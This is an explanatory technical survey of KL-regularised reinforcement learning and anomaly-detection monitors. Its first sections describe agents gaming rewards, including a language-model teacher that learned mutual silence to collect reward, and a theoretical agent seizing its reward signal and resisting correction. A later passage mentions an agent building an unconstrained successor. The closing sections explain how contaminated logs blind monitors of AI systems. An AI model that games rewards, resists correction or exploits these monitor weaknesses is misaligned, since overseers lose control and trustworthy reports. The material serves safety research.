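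The length Δ has four parts: a description of the event, a description of the reward, a number that encodes the target level of reward, and a small constant for the code that combines them. The number is awkward to write down because it combines the target with the probability that the imitator gave to the whole history so far. Cohen and colleagues note that one can choose a target that makes the number simple to write down, though this may lower the reward.

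If Δ were 100 bits, an invented figure, the switch would add at most 69 nats of KL divergence, whether the policy runs for a thousand further actions or a million. Over a million actions, that averages at most about 0.00007 nats per action. This limit does not depend on what the expert would do after the event. A policy can also copy the imitator exactly until the event, using none of a fixed KL allowance, and then use the whole allowance at once.

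This matters only if near-maximal reward is bad. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that acts in the real world and can get the most reward by seizing control of its own reward signal and preventing people from correcting it. A penalty should at least keep such an agent from reaching near-maximal reward, and the theorem shows that only a fairly tight limit would do so. The theorem establishes that a policy with near-maximal reward and a small penalty exists. Whether training would find that policy depends on the agent's ability to recognise such a strategy, and Cohen and colleagues assume it has this ability.

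### Why more demonstrations barely help

The size of the record does not appear in the limit, so giving an imitator ten times the data does not by itself justify a looser penalty. The extra data does make the imitator more accurate in situations like those in the record. But it improves the limit only because more simple events have already occurred, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe.

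Events that are simple to describe run out extremely slowly. After a million steps, "it is now step ten to the seventh" has not yet happened, and after a trillion steps, neither has "it is now step ten to the thirteenth", which is hardly longer to write. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm and the logarithm of the logarithm. They compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting road conditions that enormous datasets do not contain.

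Replacing KL divergence with another measure would not obviously help. Cohen and colleagues consider total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under a total variation limit of 0.1, a policy can move 10% of its probability to the action with the highest reward, even if the reference policy never takes that action. They prove that only actions that maximise the reward become more likely under such a limit, even when the reference policy is the expert itself. A KL penalty at least prevents actions that the reference policy never takes, so the weakness of KL here comes from using an imitation as the reference.

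### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in a real language model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, wrote the student's lines, and the same model, without further training, was the reference policy for the teacher. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each episode ended after 256 tokens.

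They first tried the usual per-token penalty but could not tune it. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when the penalty was strong enough to prevent this, the agent never started to learn. They therefore built a policy with a fixed KL budget for the entire episode, either 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with the larger budget and four with the smaller, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

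The teachers learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and gets a reward of 0.5, and empty turns are so short that many fit into one episode. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used a lot of it in the first few turns to establish a pattern of mutual silence, after which staying silent used almost none. It also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more rewards. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the spacing. It was also too small to make every reply empty, but the agent used nearly all of it trying and had moderate success.

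This matches the theorem, in which switching behavior adds divergence once and very little is added afterwards. Doubling the episode to 512 tokens with the same total budget halved the average divergence per token, but it did not make the teachers behave more normally. Empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

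GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The percentages show how often it picked the teacher named.

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model and 10-nat teacher | Untrained model, 84.7% | Untrained model, 71.0% |
| Untrained model and 20-nat teacher | Untrained model, 88.7% | Untrained model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher and 20-nat teacher | 10-nat teacher, 82.3% | 10-nat teacher, 85.7% |

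Cohen and colleagues use a rough calculation to argue that the agents probably exploited an error in the imitation rather than a habit in the training text. As with the rare faults discussed earlier, 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour universal if the source shows it once in e^10 cases, or about once in 22,000. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations written by people has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but moved more than 10 nats from the people whom the model imitates.

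The argument is suggestive, but nobody counted the conversations. It also fits a teacher who is always silent better than one who is sometimes silent. A policy that shows a behaviour in half its conversations can stay within 10 nats of a source that shows it once in two billion. The low penalty for continued silence may also be correct, since a real transcript with five blank turns probably does continue with a sixth.

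Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is not a realistic learning algorithm, and they wrote in 2024 that their model and training process were too weak to test the theory directly. The theorem relies on reward-maximising policies being simple to describe. The experiment does not confirm this step, because silence is simple for reasons other than maximising this particular reward. The experiment does support the claim that reinforcement learning can find a simple behaviour to which the imitation gives a little probability, and make it more likely while diverging only modestly from the imitation. A limit of 10 nats on that divergence did not prevent this.

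### Taking the lowest plausible probability

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty but replacing the imitator with one that deliberately underestimates how likely the expert is to take any given action. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes the design.

The imitator ranks its models of the expert by current weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it, where α is a small number the developer chooses. For each action, it then takes the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns to that action. Because the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than one, and the imitator defers to the expert with the leftover probability.

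In the coin example, "never heads" is one of the plausible models, so the minimum for heads is zero. More generally, if the true model of the expert is among those kept, the minimum for every action is no higher than the expert's own probability. Lowering the reference probabilities can only raise the divergence, and therefore

KL(π ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π ‖ τ)

Theorem 4 of the paper by Cohen and colleagues shows that any policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within 10 nats of the expert, which closes the gap in the coin example. The imitator assigns zero probability to any act the expert would never perform, so no policy with a finite penalty can perform it. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as a move from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

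The guarantee requires the true model to stay in the set. If the true model starts with weight w, choosing α below δ · w keeps it there forever with probability at least 1 − δ. If w is one in a million and the tolerated failure rate δ is 1%, α has to be below one in a hundred million. But developers train an imitator because they don't know which model is the true one, so they don't know w either.

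A small α also admits more models, and more models mean more disagreement and more calls for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove a limit on those calls. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

(number of actions) · (24/w + 12) / α³

Because this is finite, the probability of asking falls towards zero, but it may fall so slowly that the total number of questions is still infinite. With two actions and the values above, the limit is about 5 × 10^31, which is too large to be reassuring in practice.

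Cohen, Hutter and Nanda got far better results in a toy example. They simulated a travel agency employee who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by setting four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The imitator considered about half a million models of her, with α at 10^(−14). At one point the plausible models gave one recommendation probabilities of 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30 and 0.44, and the imitator used the lowest. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which needed a recommendation, it asked her about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. However, one of the half-million models matched the employee exactly, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede will not happen in many realistic settings.

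Nobody knows how to build this imitator for a large language model. It has to track the weights of an enormous class of programs, and Cohen and colleagues call a tractable approximation an open question. An obvious candidate is to train several networks and use the lowest probability any of them assigns, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant possibility. If all the networks have the same blind spot, so does the minimum. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a related, computable method that can sample outputs in proportion to the lowest probability among several models and otherwise abstains, but they warn that the output distributions of even harmless language models may overlap very little.

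The pessimistic imitator would also have drawbacks even if it worked. It can give so little probability to every action that the agent cannot act, so experts have to remain available. It rules out good actions that no expert would think of along with the bad ones, and Cohen and colleagues accept that this could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

### Handing over in unfamiliar situations

Later work keeps the idea of asking for help but drops the imitation. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) let an agent maximise reward directly but make it treat a huge loss as possible. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's beliefs allow rewards as low as −L. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected reward falls to −1 or below.

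If the agent gives probability p to permanent disaster, its expected reward is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. The mentor therefore takes over once p reaches 2/(L + 1), which is 0.2% for L = 999. After a long run of good rewards, the agent becomes confident about familiar situations, but a simple, unprecedented event raises its probability of disaster again. The twin-program argument that made the switch easy in the earlier theorem now helps the developer. The agent's explanations of the world include programs that match everything so far and then deliver −L once the event has happened, and these programs have more weight when the event is simpler.

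Ebtekar and Cohen prove that with a large enough L, the agent never causes a given simple event unless a mentor has caused it before. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the L required. They also show that the agent calls on its mentors less and less often and eventually performs about as well as the best of them. However, the agent is not computable, and it does not distinguish welcome novelty from dangerous novelty. They add that it might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor who takes over may be unable to stop that successor.

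Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, replace program length with a measure of similarity between situations. Their agent asks the mentor for help when its situation is unlike any it has met. They assume that what the agent has learned carries over to similar situations, and does so less reliably the more the situations differ. Under that assumption, both the number of questions and the agent's total shortfall against the mentor grow more slowly than the number of steps T, even when some mistakes are irreversible.

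The limit on the shortfall grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. This is T^0.75 with one dimension and about T^0.95 with ten. With ten dimensions, running the agent a thousand times longer lowers the limit on the average shortfall per step by only about 27%. The difficulty of foreseeing new situations also remains, but it now lies in choosing a similarity measure. A measure that puts a dangerous situation close to a harmless one would lead the agent to act when it should ask.

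### An imitator that is too sure of itself

Robotics researchers met the opposite error. A robot's action is often a set of continuous quantities, such as the forces on its joints, and a policy usually gives each one a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a mean and a variance. For a single quantity, with mean μ and standard deviation σ under the trained policy and μ₀ and σ₀ under the reference policy, the KL divergence is

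KL(π ‖ π₀) = ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²]/(2σ₀²) − 1/2

The reference policy's variance σ₀² is in the denominator. If the reference policy is very sure of its action, even a modest disagreement about the mean becomes very expensive. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, show that the force with which the penalty pulls on an action a also grows as one over the variance:

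gradient of ln π₀(a) = −(a − μ₀)/σ₀²

Suppose the trained policy has a standard deviation of 0.1 and prefers an action 0.5 away from the one the reference policy recommends.

| Variance of the reference policy | KL divergence | Size of the pull towards the reference action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6 nats | 2 |
| 0.01 | 12.5 nats | 50 |
| 0.001 | 128 nats | 500 |

Training multiplies the pull by the penalty strength and balances it against the pull from the reward. A pull 250 times as strong helps if the recommended action is good. But the recommended action is often poor in situations that no demonstration covers, so a sensible reference policy would have a large variance there.

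Neural imitators tend to become more certain in situations their training data doesn't cover. The usual training makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, which uses the network's capacity on the recorded situations and doesn't reward a large variance elsewhere. Rudner and colleagues examined an imitator trained on demonstrations of a simulated robot hand opening a door. Its variance was fairly small near the demonstrations and almost zero away from them, where it kept shrinking as training went on. The penalty for deviating from the imitator was therefore strictest in the states where the imitator had the least evidence.

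To test whether the variance itself harms training, the researchers gave the reference policy a fixed mean that reaches 60% of the best performance in simulated walking tasks. They set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 everywhere. As the variance fell, the penalty and the gradients exploded, and the trained policy's returns (total rewards) grew more slowly or collapsed. They could not test smaller values because the numbers overflowed.

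The result was starker on the door task, where Rudner and colleagues used a reference policy whose mean action opened the door about 80% of the time. They kept that mean and changed only how they estimated the variance. Standard neural-network estimates made the reference policy overconfident, and the policies trained against it reached success rates of at most 20%, far below its own, and eventually got worse. With a variance that grows away from the demonstrations, the success rate was close to 100%.

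### Letting the variance grow away from the data

The better variance came from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the action in a new state by comparing that state with the recorded ones. The developer chooses the kernel, a function that measures how similar two states are. With a starting variance of 1 and a single noiseless demonstration, the variance in a new state is one minus the square of its similarity to the demonstrated state. At a similarity of 0.9 the variance is 0.19, and at 0.1 it is 0.99. Far from all the demonstrations, the penalty is therefore weak, and the reward determines the action.

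With this reference policy, Rudner and colleagues reached a stable 90% success rate on the door task within 100,000 interactions. AWAC, the best earlier method, needed four times as many interactions and was much less stable. Their method also earned higher returns than all the alternatives on three simulated walking tasks. On the task with a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, it did as well with one demonstration as with 15.

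Simpler repairs did not reliably solve the problem. Putting a floor under the variance prevents the explosion but does not raise the variance where the imitator lacks data, so the penalty still pulls towards bad actions. The neural reference policies in the door comparison already had a floor of about 0.01 and still failed. Rewarding spread-out predictions during imitation helped a little, but the variance remained highest near the demonstrations. Averaging several networks did not fully prevent the collapse. On HalfCheetah with all 15 demonstrations, however, this averaging came close to matching the Gaussian process, so the harm depends on the task and the amount of demonstration data.

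The increase in computing time was moderate. One round of training on HalfCheetah went from 12 seconds to 16 with 1,000 recorded steps, and to 47 with 15,000. The time needed to evaluate the reference policy grows with the square of the number of recorded steps, which would rule out applying the method directly to the billions of words used to train a language model. The developer also needs a kernel that measures similarity well. Similarity between joint angles is fairly easy to define, but two sentences that differ by one "not" can call for opposite replies.

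A Gaussian-process reference loosens the penalty in unfamiliar states, while a pessimistic imitator tightens it there and asks for help. The better choice depends on the reward. In the door task, the robot was rewarded for success at the task itself, so it needed to pursue the reward into unfamiliar states. A pessimistic imitator would have stopped the robot hand at each unfamiliar position to wait for a person. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with agents whose reward is flawed. For those agents, a reference policy that loosens the penalty in every new situation would make it even easier to switch to reward-seeking. A developer who trusts neither the reward nor the imitation in a new situation needs a third source of information, which the mentors provide.

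Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, found a related problem in a small language model with 85 million parameters. They taught it to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step, and then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight digits. Success depended on a few tokens where the model was prone to treat the number as shorter than it was. Whenever it got one of these wrong, the final answer was also wrong. Under the ordinary KL penalty, the probability of the right token rose during training and then often fell back to its starting value.

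They multiplied the penalty at each token by the reference model's certainty, raised to some power. Certainty is 1 when the model gives all its probability to one token and 0 when it gives every token the same probability. With a power of 10, a token with a certainty of 0.999 keeps 99% of its penalty, and one with a certainty of 0.87 keeps about a quarter. The altered penalty clearly improved learning, and the model kept a high probability on the right tokens.

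This worked because the reference model was noticeably less certain at the tokens where it tended to be wrong. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address overconfidence. If the reference model were certain but wrong, like the imitator in the door task, nearly the full penalty would still apply to every correction.

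## Anomaly detectors trained on contaminated normal data

A bank that trains a fraud detector on last year's payments can remove the frauds it knows about, but undetected ones stay in the training data and count as normal.

Developers usually build an anomaly detector in two steps. They fit a scoring model that gives every case an anomaly score, then choose a threshold from the scores of a set of reference cases. Hidden bad cases can cause errors at both steps. In the training data, they lead the model to treat similar cases as ordinary and give them lower scores. In the reference data, they usually raise the threshold. Both errors make the detector more likely to miss bad cases, but they need different fixes.

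### What the scoring model learns

Suppose a share ε of the training data is bad. A model that estimates how probable each case is then learns a mixture of two distributions:

p(x) = (1 − ε) · p₀(x) + ε · p₁(x)

Here p₀ is the distribution of clean cases and p₁ is the distribution of hidden bad cases. The data source itself is contaminated, so training on more data from it only brings the model closer to the mixture of p₀ and p₁.

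Suppose a file of 1,000 payments contains 50 unnoticed frauds that all follow one pattern, and 1% of the legitimate payments are of one unusual kind. The fraud pattern then has a probability of 5% in the file, and the unusual legitimate kind has a probability of 0.95%. If the anomaly score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, the fraud scores 3.0 and the unusual legitimate payment scores 4.7, so the legitimate payment looks more suspicious. If the 50 frauds had all been different, each would have had a probability of 0.1% and a score of 6.9. Contamination therefore hides repeated frauds much better than unrelated ones.

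Detectors that do not estimate probabilities have the same problem. *Serial-OE* (Kuroyanagi, Hayashi and colleagues, 2024) is about recognising machine faults by sound. A common method is the autoencoder, a network that compresses a recording and then tries to rebuild it. A poor reconstruction signals a fault. If the training data includes faulty sounds, the network learns to rebuild those too, so poor reconstruction becomes a less reliable sign of a fault.

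Gao, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing*, measured how contaminated training data affects a time series anomaly detector. Their method, CAPS, treats stretches of a series as normal, adds simulated anomalies to copies of them, and trains a detector to mark the added parts. A real anomaly in the original stretch therefore enters training labeled "normal".

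The experiment used 100 normal windows from each of 17 series in a public collection called IOPS, and replaced between 0% and 30% of them with windows that contained real anomalies from the other series. Each setting was run five times. The table shows two of the experiment's accuracy measures, for which higher is better. Standard-F1 combines the share of anomalous points that the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. VUS-PR combines similar shares across many alarm thresholds and allows for anomalies that span a period of time.

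| Contaminated windows | Standard-F1 | VUS-PR |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.5 | 34.1 |
| 1% | 35.0 | 31.2 |
| 5% | 32.7 | 29.4 |
| 10% | 31.7 | 29.5 |
| 20% | 29.2 | 26.5 |
| 30% | 33.3 | 26.7 |

VUS-PR lost about a fifth of its value, and contaminating one window in 100 accounted for more than a third of that loss. The decline is uneven, and Standard-F1 partly recovered at 30%, so small differences between rows may be noise. The test may also be mild. The planted anomalies came from other series, so they may not have resembled the ones the detector later had to find, and CAPS also learns from simulated anomalies, unlike a detector trained only on the contaminated record.

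### How hidden cases move the threshold

A developer who wants a particular false alarm rate can set the threshold with a conformal p-value. The developer scores n reference cases that the scoring model did not train on and compares each new case with them:

p = (1 + number of reference cases that score at least as high as the new case) / (n + 1)

The detector flags the new case if p is no larger than the target false alarm rate, α. If the reference cases are clean, a new normal case is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so its chance of landing in the top fraction α and being flagged is at most α. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that this holds for almost any scoring model. A poor model still keeps the false alarm rate within α, but it detects few anomalies.

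If the reference set contains the 1,000 payments, 950 legitimate and 50 fraudulent, and the scoring model works perfectly, every fraud scores higher than every legitimate payment. With a target of 2%, the detector flags a new payment if (1 + count)/1,001 is at most 0.02, which means that at most 19 reference payments score at least as high as the new one.

Suppose a fraud detector's reference data contains 950 legitimate payments and 50 old frauds. A new fraud of the same kind scores higher than every legitimate payment, but it is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 51st among the frauds. The detector flags it only if it ranks in the top 20, so it catches 20 in 51 such frauds, or about 39%. If the reference data contained only the 950 legitimate payments, the new fraud's p-value would be 1/951 and the detector would catch every such fraud.

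The same calculation for other files of 1,000 payments shows that the number of hidden frauds matters most once it exceeds the number of places above the threshold.

| Hidden frauds in the file | Chance of catching a new fraud | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 100% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 95% | 0% |
| 50 | 39% | 0% |
| 100 | 20% | 0% |

The monitor with 50 hidden frauds also looks better than it is. If 5% of new payments are frauds of the same kind, it flags about 2% of all payments, the rate the bank asked for, and every payment it flags is a fraud. The bank's investigators therefore have no reason to suspect that it misses 61% of the frauds.

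A step in a proof by Bashari and colleagues gives a general limit. A new case from the same mixture as the reference data is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the detector flags it with probability at most α. Splitting that probability into its clean and bad parts gives

(1 − ε) · false alarm rate + ε · power ≤ α

Power against the kind of bad case already in the file therefore cannot exceed α/ε, however good the scoring model is. With a target false alarm rate of 2% and 5% contamination, the ceiling is 40%. Lowering the target to 0.5% reduces the ceiling to 10%. A bank that knew about the contamination could raise the target instead. In the example, with 50 hidden frauds, a nominal target of 6% would catch every new fraud, with a real false alarm rate of about 1%.

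### When contamination costs power and when it raises false alarms

The example assumes that the bad cases score high. Bashari and colleagues prove a result, their Lemma 2.2, that covers other cases too. With n₀ clean and n₁ bad reference cases,

false alarm rate ≤ α − [n₁/(n₀ + 1)] · (1 − α − F)

F is the expected share of bad reference cases that score at or below the threshold. The threshold leaves room for a fixed number of reference cases above it, so each bad case above it leaves room for one fewer clean case. In the example, 31 of the 50 frauds score at or below the threshold, so F is 0.62 and the limit on the false alarm rate is about 0.1%.

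Contamination cannot push false alarms above the target as long as F is less than 1 − α. With a 2% target, this requires more than 2% of the bad cases to score above the threshold. Scores unrelated to whether a case is bad would put about 2% of them there, so the scoring model needs to be only slightly better than chance.

*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about searches for new particles: the method "fails safe" if contaminating cases tend to score higher than clean ones. Each case in the contaminated reference can then be paired with a clean case that scores no higher, so contamination can only increase the number of reference cases that score at least as high as the event being tested. This raises the p-value and makes a background event less likely to trigger a false discovery.

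Whether a detector trained on contaminated data is safe to use depends on which mistake is worse. A physicist may prefer missing a particle to announcing a false discovery. An operator watching for dangerous behaviour would usually rather investigate a false alarm than miss a real case, but contamination makes the detector more likely to miss real cases.

If the bad cases score low, the condition fails and false alarms can exceed the target, but only slightly. For example, if all 50 frauds score below every legitimate payment, F is 1 and the limit rises from 2% to only 2.1%. The detector would miss every new fraud of that kind, and cleaning the reference set would not help, because the scoring model ranks those frauds below legitimate payments. Contaminated training data can cause this, as it did when the repeated fraud scored 3.0 and an unusual legitimate payment scored 4.7.

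### How much power is lost on real data

Bashari and colleagues tested these predictions on nine public datasets, three containing tables and six containing images. The image tests used pictures from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles, as normal cases. The outliers came from a different dataset each time, such as handwritten digits, textures or photographs of places. The researchers contaminated the training and reference sets at the same rate, set a target false alarm rate of 1%, and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data.

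The table compares five ways of setting the threshold. Power is relative to the uncleaned reference set, so 1.96 means the method caught 1.96 times as many outliers. The percentages in brackets are actual false alarm rates.

| Reference set | 1% contamination | 3% contamination | 5% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left as it is | 1.00 (0.8%) | 1.00 (0.5%) | 1.00 (0.4%) |
| All outliers removed | 1.17 (1.0%) | 1.55 (1.0%) | 1.96 (0.9%) |
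| Highest scores deleted | 1.66 (1.7%) | 2.79 (2.7%) | 4.16 (3.6%) |
| Small clean sample | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| 50 most suspicious cases checked | 1.17 (1.0%) | 1.52 (1.0%) | 1.79 (0.8%) |

False alarms fell as contamination rose, as the lemma predicts. Compared with using a clean reference set, the detector lost about 14% of its power at 1% contamination, 35% at 3% and 49% at 5%. The general limit above implies that, at 5% contamination and a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the detector caught at most about 12% of the outliers, so even with the clean threshold it caught at most about a quarter.

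The loss of power was smaller when the target false alarm rate was higher. In a second set of image tests, where the fully cleaned reference gave a false alarm rate of about 3%, removing all the outliers raised power by 6%, 24% and 45% at the three contamination levels. This fits the ceiling of α/ε, which matters less as the target rises.

Every method in the comparison used the same scoring model, which had been trained on contaminated data. The comparison therefore measures only the damage to the threshold and excludes any harm contamination had already done to the scoring model. Bashari and colleagues note that on the tabular dataset shuttle, with a 2% target, the model became worse at separating outliers from normal cases as contamination increased.

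### Cleaning the reference set

The simplest repair is to delete the cases with the highest scores. This would work perfectly in the payments example, where every fraud outscores every legitimate payment. In real data, the scores of clean and anomalous cases overlap, so the deletion also removes unusual clean cases and the threshold falls too far, as it did when an analyst deleted 30 legitimate payments from a clean file. In the image tests, the researchers deleted exactly as many cases as there were outliers, a number a real operator would not know. Even with that advantage, the repair raised false alarms to 3.6% against a target of 1%, while power rose fourfold.

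Experts can also check a random sample, so that the detector uses only the cases they confirm as clean. This sample has no contamination, but it may be too small for the detector to flag anything. With n reference cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% target needs at least 99 clean cases and a 0.1% target needs 999. In the image tests, experts could check only 50 cases, so the detector could not flag any case, however extreme.

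A sample just above the minimum is still unreliable. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* explains that the guarantee on false alarms is an average over all the reference samples a developer might have drawn, and stronger guarantees for the particular sample in use reduce power. With 99 clean cases and a 1% target, the threshold is the highest score in the sample. About one such sample in seven contains no case from the most unusual 2% of normal behaviour, and the detector then has a false alarm rate above 2%. With 9,999 clean cases, this would almost never happen. *Beyond Validity* (2026) finds that power can also differ by tens of percentage points between reference samples of the same size.

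On the shuttle data, the detector trained on the small clean sample caught fewer outliers than the one trained on the large contaminated set. A large reference set with a few bad cases can therefore be more useful than a small clean one.

Bashari and colleagues propose a method called Label-Trim, in which experts spend the same amount of time checking the reference cases with the highest scores. The developer removes only the cases that the experts confirm as bad. Unusual clean cases stay in the set, so the threshold does not fall too far. In the payments example, checking 50 random cases would find two or three frauds on average, while checking the 50 highest-scoring cases would find every fraud in the set.

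The image results were close to those of a fully cleaned set. Label-Trim recovered all of the lost power at 1% contamination, about 94% at 3% and about 82% at 5%, without exceeding the 1% target. On the shuttle data with 3% contamination, 40 to 50 checks gave almost the same power as perfect cleaning.

The proof that Label-Trim approximately keeps to the target false alarm rate covers at most α(n + 1) checks, which is 20 for the file of 1,000 payments. Removing the 20 highest-scoring frauds would raise the chance of catching a new one from 39% to about 76%. Checking all 50 would raise it to 100%, but that exceeds the proof's limit. In the shuttle tests, false alarms stayed within the target even with more checks than the proof covers, which the researchers attribute to outliers that were not adversarial.

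Label-Trim also depends on the scoring model to put bad cases near the top. With the model that gave the repeated fraud a score of 3.0, experts working down the list would check the unusual legitimate payments before reaching any fraud. The experts must also recognise bad cases, and an expert whose judgment has the same fault as the data will leave them in.

The confirmed bad cases can still be useful after the developer removes them from the reference set. Kuroyanagi and colleagues train their scoring model to separate normal machine sounds from other sounds, so they can add a few recordings of real faults to the other sounds without changing the design. They warn that some methods of this kind become biased towards the faults used in training.

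### Corrections that assume a limit on contamination

An operator who cannot check individual cases may still be able to say that at most b of the reference cases are bad. Dubey, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *LLmFPCA-detect*, use such a limit to correct the p-value. Their system screens series of dated texts, such as clinical notes or customer reviews, for people whose records have become unusual. Write C for the number of reference cases that score at least as high as the new one. The two corrected p-values, each capped at 1, are

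subset correction: p = (1 + C)/(n − b + 1)

replacement correction: p = (1 + b + C)/(n + 1)

The subset correction applies when bad cases entered the reference set regardless of any case's score. It divides by the minimum number of clean cases, since the operator does not know which ones are clean. The replacement correction covers a worse situation, where up to b clean cases were replaced and may have been chosen by their scores. It assumes that every missing case would have scored higher than the new case being tested.

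Both corrections make p-values larger, so they protect against extra false alarms but cannot restore lost power. For the 950 legitimate payments and 50 frauds, with b set correctly to 50, the subset correction lowers the chance of catching a new fraud from 39% to 37%. The replacement correction allows no p-value below 51/1,001, or 5.1%, so a detector with a 2% target never flags anything.

Dubey and colleagues compared the corrections on simulated records with a target of 5%, and gave each correction the true number of bad cases. Power could not reach 100% because some planted changes fell between observations and left no trace in the record.

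| Reference set | Correction | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 4.8% | 63% |
| 20% bad cases with high scores | None | 0.1% | 23% |
| 20% bad cases with low scores | None | 5.7% | 65% |
| 20% bad cases with low scores | Subset | 4.5% | 63% |
| Top 5% of clean cases replaced | None | 9.4% | 70% |
| Top 5% of clean cases replaced | Replacement | 0.3% | 4% |
| Top 20% of clean cases replaced | None | 24.2% | 78% |
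| Top 20% of clean cases replaced | Replacement | 0% | 0% |

The first rows match the lemma, in that high-scoring bad cases greatly reduce power and low-scoring ones slightly raise the false alarm rate. Replacement raises the false alarm rate much more. In the simulation, blank records replaced the highest-scoring clean cases, which has almost the same effect as deleting them. The false alarm rate is then close to the target plus the share replaced, or 25% in the worst case shown. The subset correction does not help here, because the remaining clean cases are no longer a fair sample.

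The replacement correction is practical only when the target false alarm rate is higher than the assumed contamination rate. With 5% of cases replaced, raising the target from 5% to 10% gave a false alarm rate of 9.7% and a power of 70%. For a monitor that has to keep false alarms to 1%, the correction would be impractical even if it assumed that at most 1% of cases were replaced.

In a separate test, Dubey and colleagues contaminated 10% of the data used to fit the scoring model and kept the reference set clean. The false alarm rate stayed at 5.0%, although the simulation also made the groups of people hard to tell apart. Clean reference cases can control the false alarm rate even when the scoring model has learned from contaminated data, but they do not correct how that model ranks cases.

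The limit b has to come from outside the data. Dubey and colleagues note that an overall contamination rate is not enough when the detector compares people within groups, because the bad cases may be concentrated in one group. When they applied their system to Amazon reviewers, they did not know how many of the reference reviewers were unusual, so they treated b as an assumption to vary.

A small clean sample can at least show whether a larger file is contaminated. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) describes tests that compare a whole batch with a trusted sample. In simulations with batches of 100 cases and a contamination factor of 0.3, the best of these tests detected the contamination almost every time with as few as 20 trusted cases. That is far fewer than a detector needs to flag individual cases at a 1% target. However, 30% is heavy contamination,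 and detecting contamination does not by itself give the upper limit that the corrections require.

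## Monitors that learn normal from an AI system's own record

An AI system's own logs are the easiest record of its normal behaviour to obtain. A monitor can learn from these logs and flag any behaviour that departs from them. In their survey of agent logs, Wang and colleagues define this kind of monitoring as finding departures from normal or expected behaviour. A system's normal behaviour is the same as its expected behaviour only if it has behaved as its developers intended.

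One model produces an AI system's entire record, so a fault can appear throughout it, whereas hidden frauds are usually a small share of a file of payments. A widespread fault makes Bashari and colleagues' ceiling on power very low, because that ceiling is the target false alarm rate divided by the fault's share of the record. When 80% of the recorded replies are flattering and the target is 1%, the monitor flags at most 1.25% of new flattering replies. When all the recorded replies are flattering, it flags at most 1% of new ones, which is how often it flags normal behaviour.

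*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that trains a second model to reproduce a suspect model's activations (the internal numbers a network computes to produce its output) on ordinary prompts. The two models then differ little on ordinary prompts but a lot on prompts that trigger a hidden behaviour. The method depends on keeping such prompts out of the second model's training data, because otherwise that model would learn the hidden behaviour too and the difference would disappear.

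These monitors also flag harmless new behaviour, such as the honest corrections of a repaired assistant. Even so, experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems outside human control, favoured anomaly detection as the most practical approach, partly because it can catch threats nobody has seen before. The study adds that anomaly detection has a mixed record in cybersecurity and that hand-written descriptions of known threats have historically worked better.

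### Looking for unusual reasons

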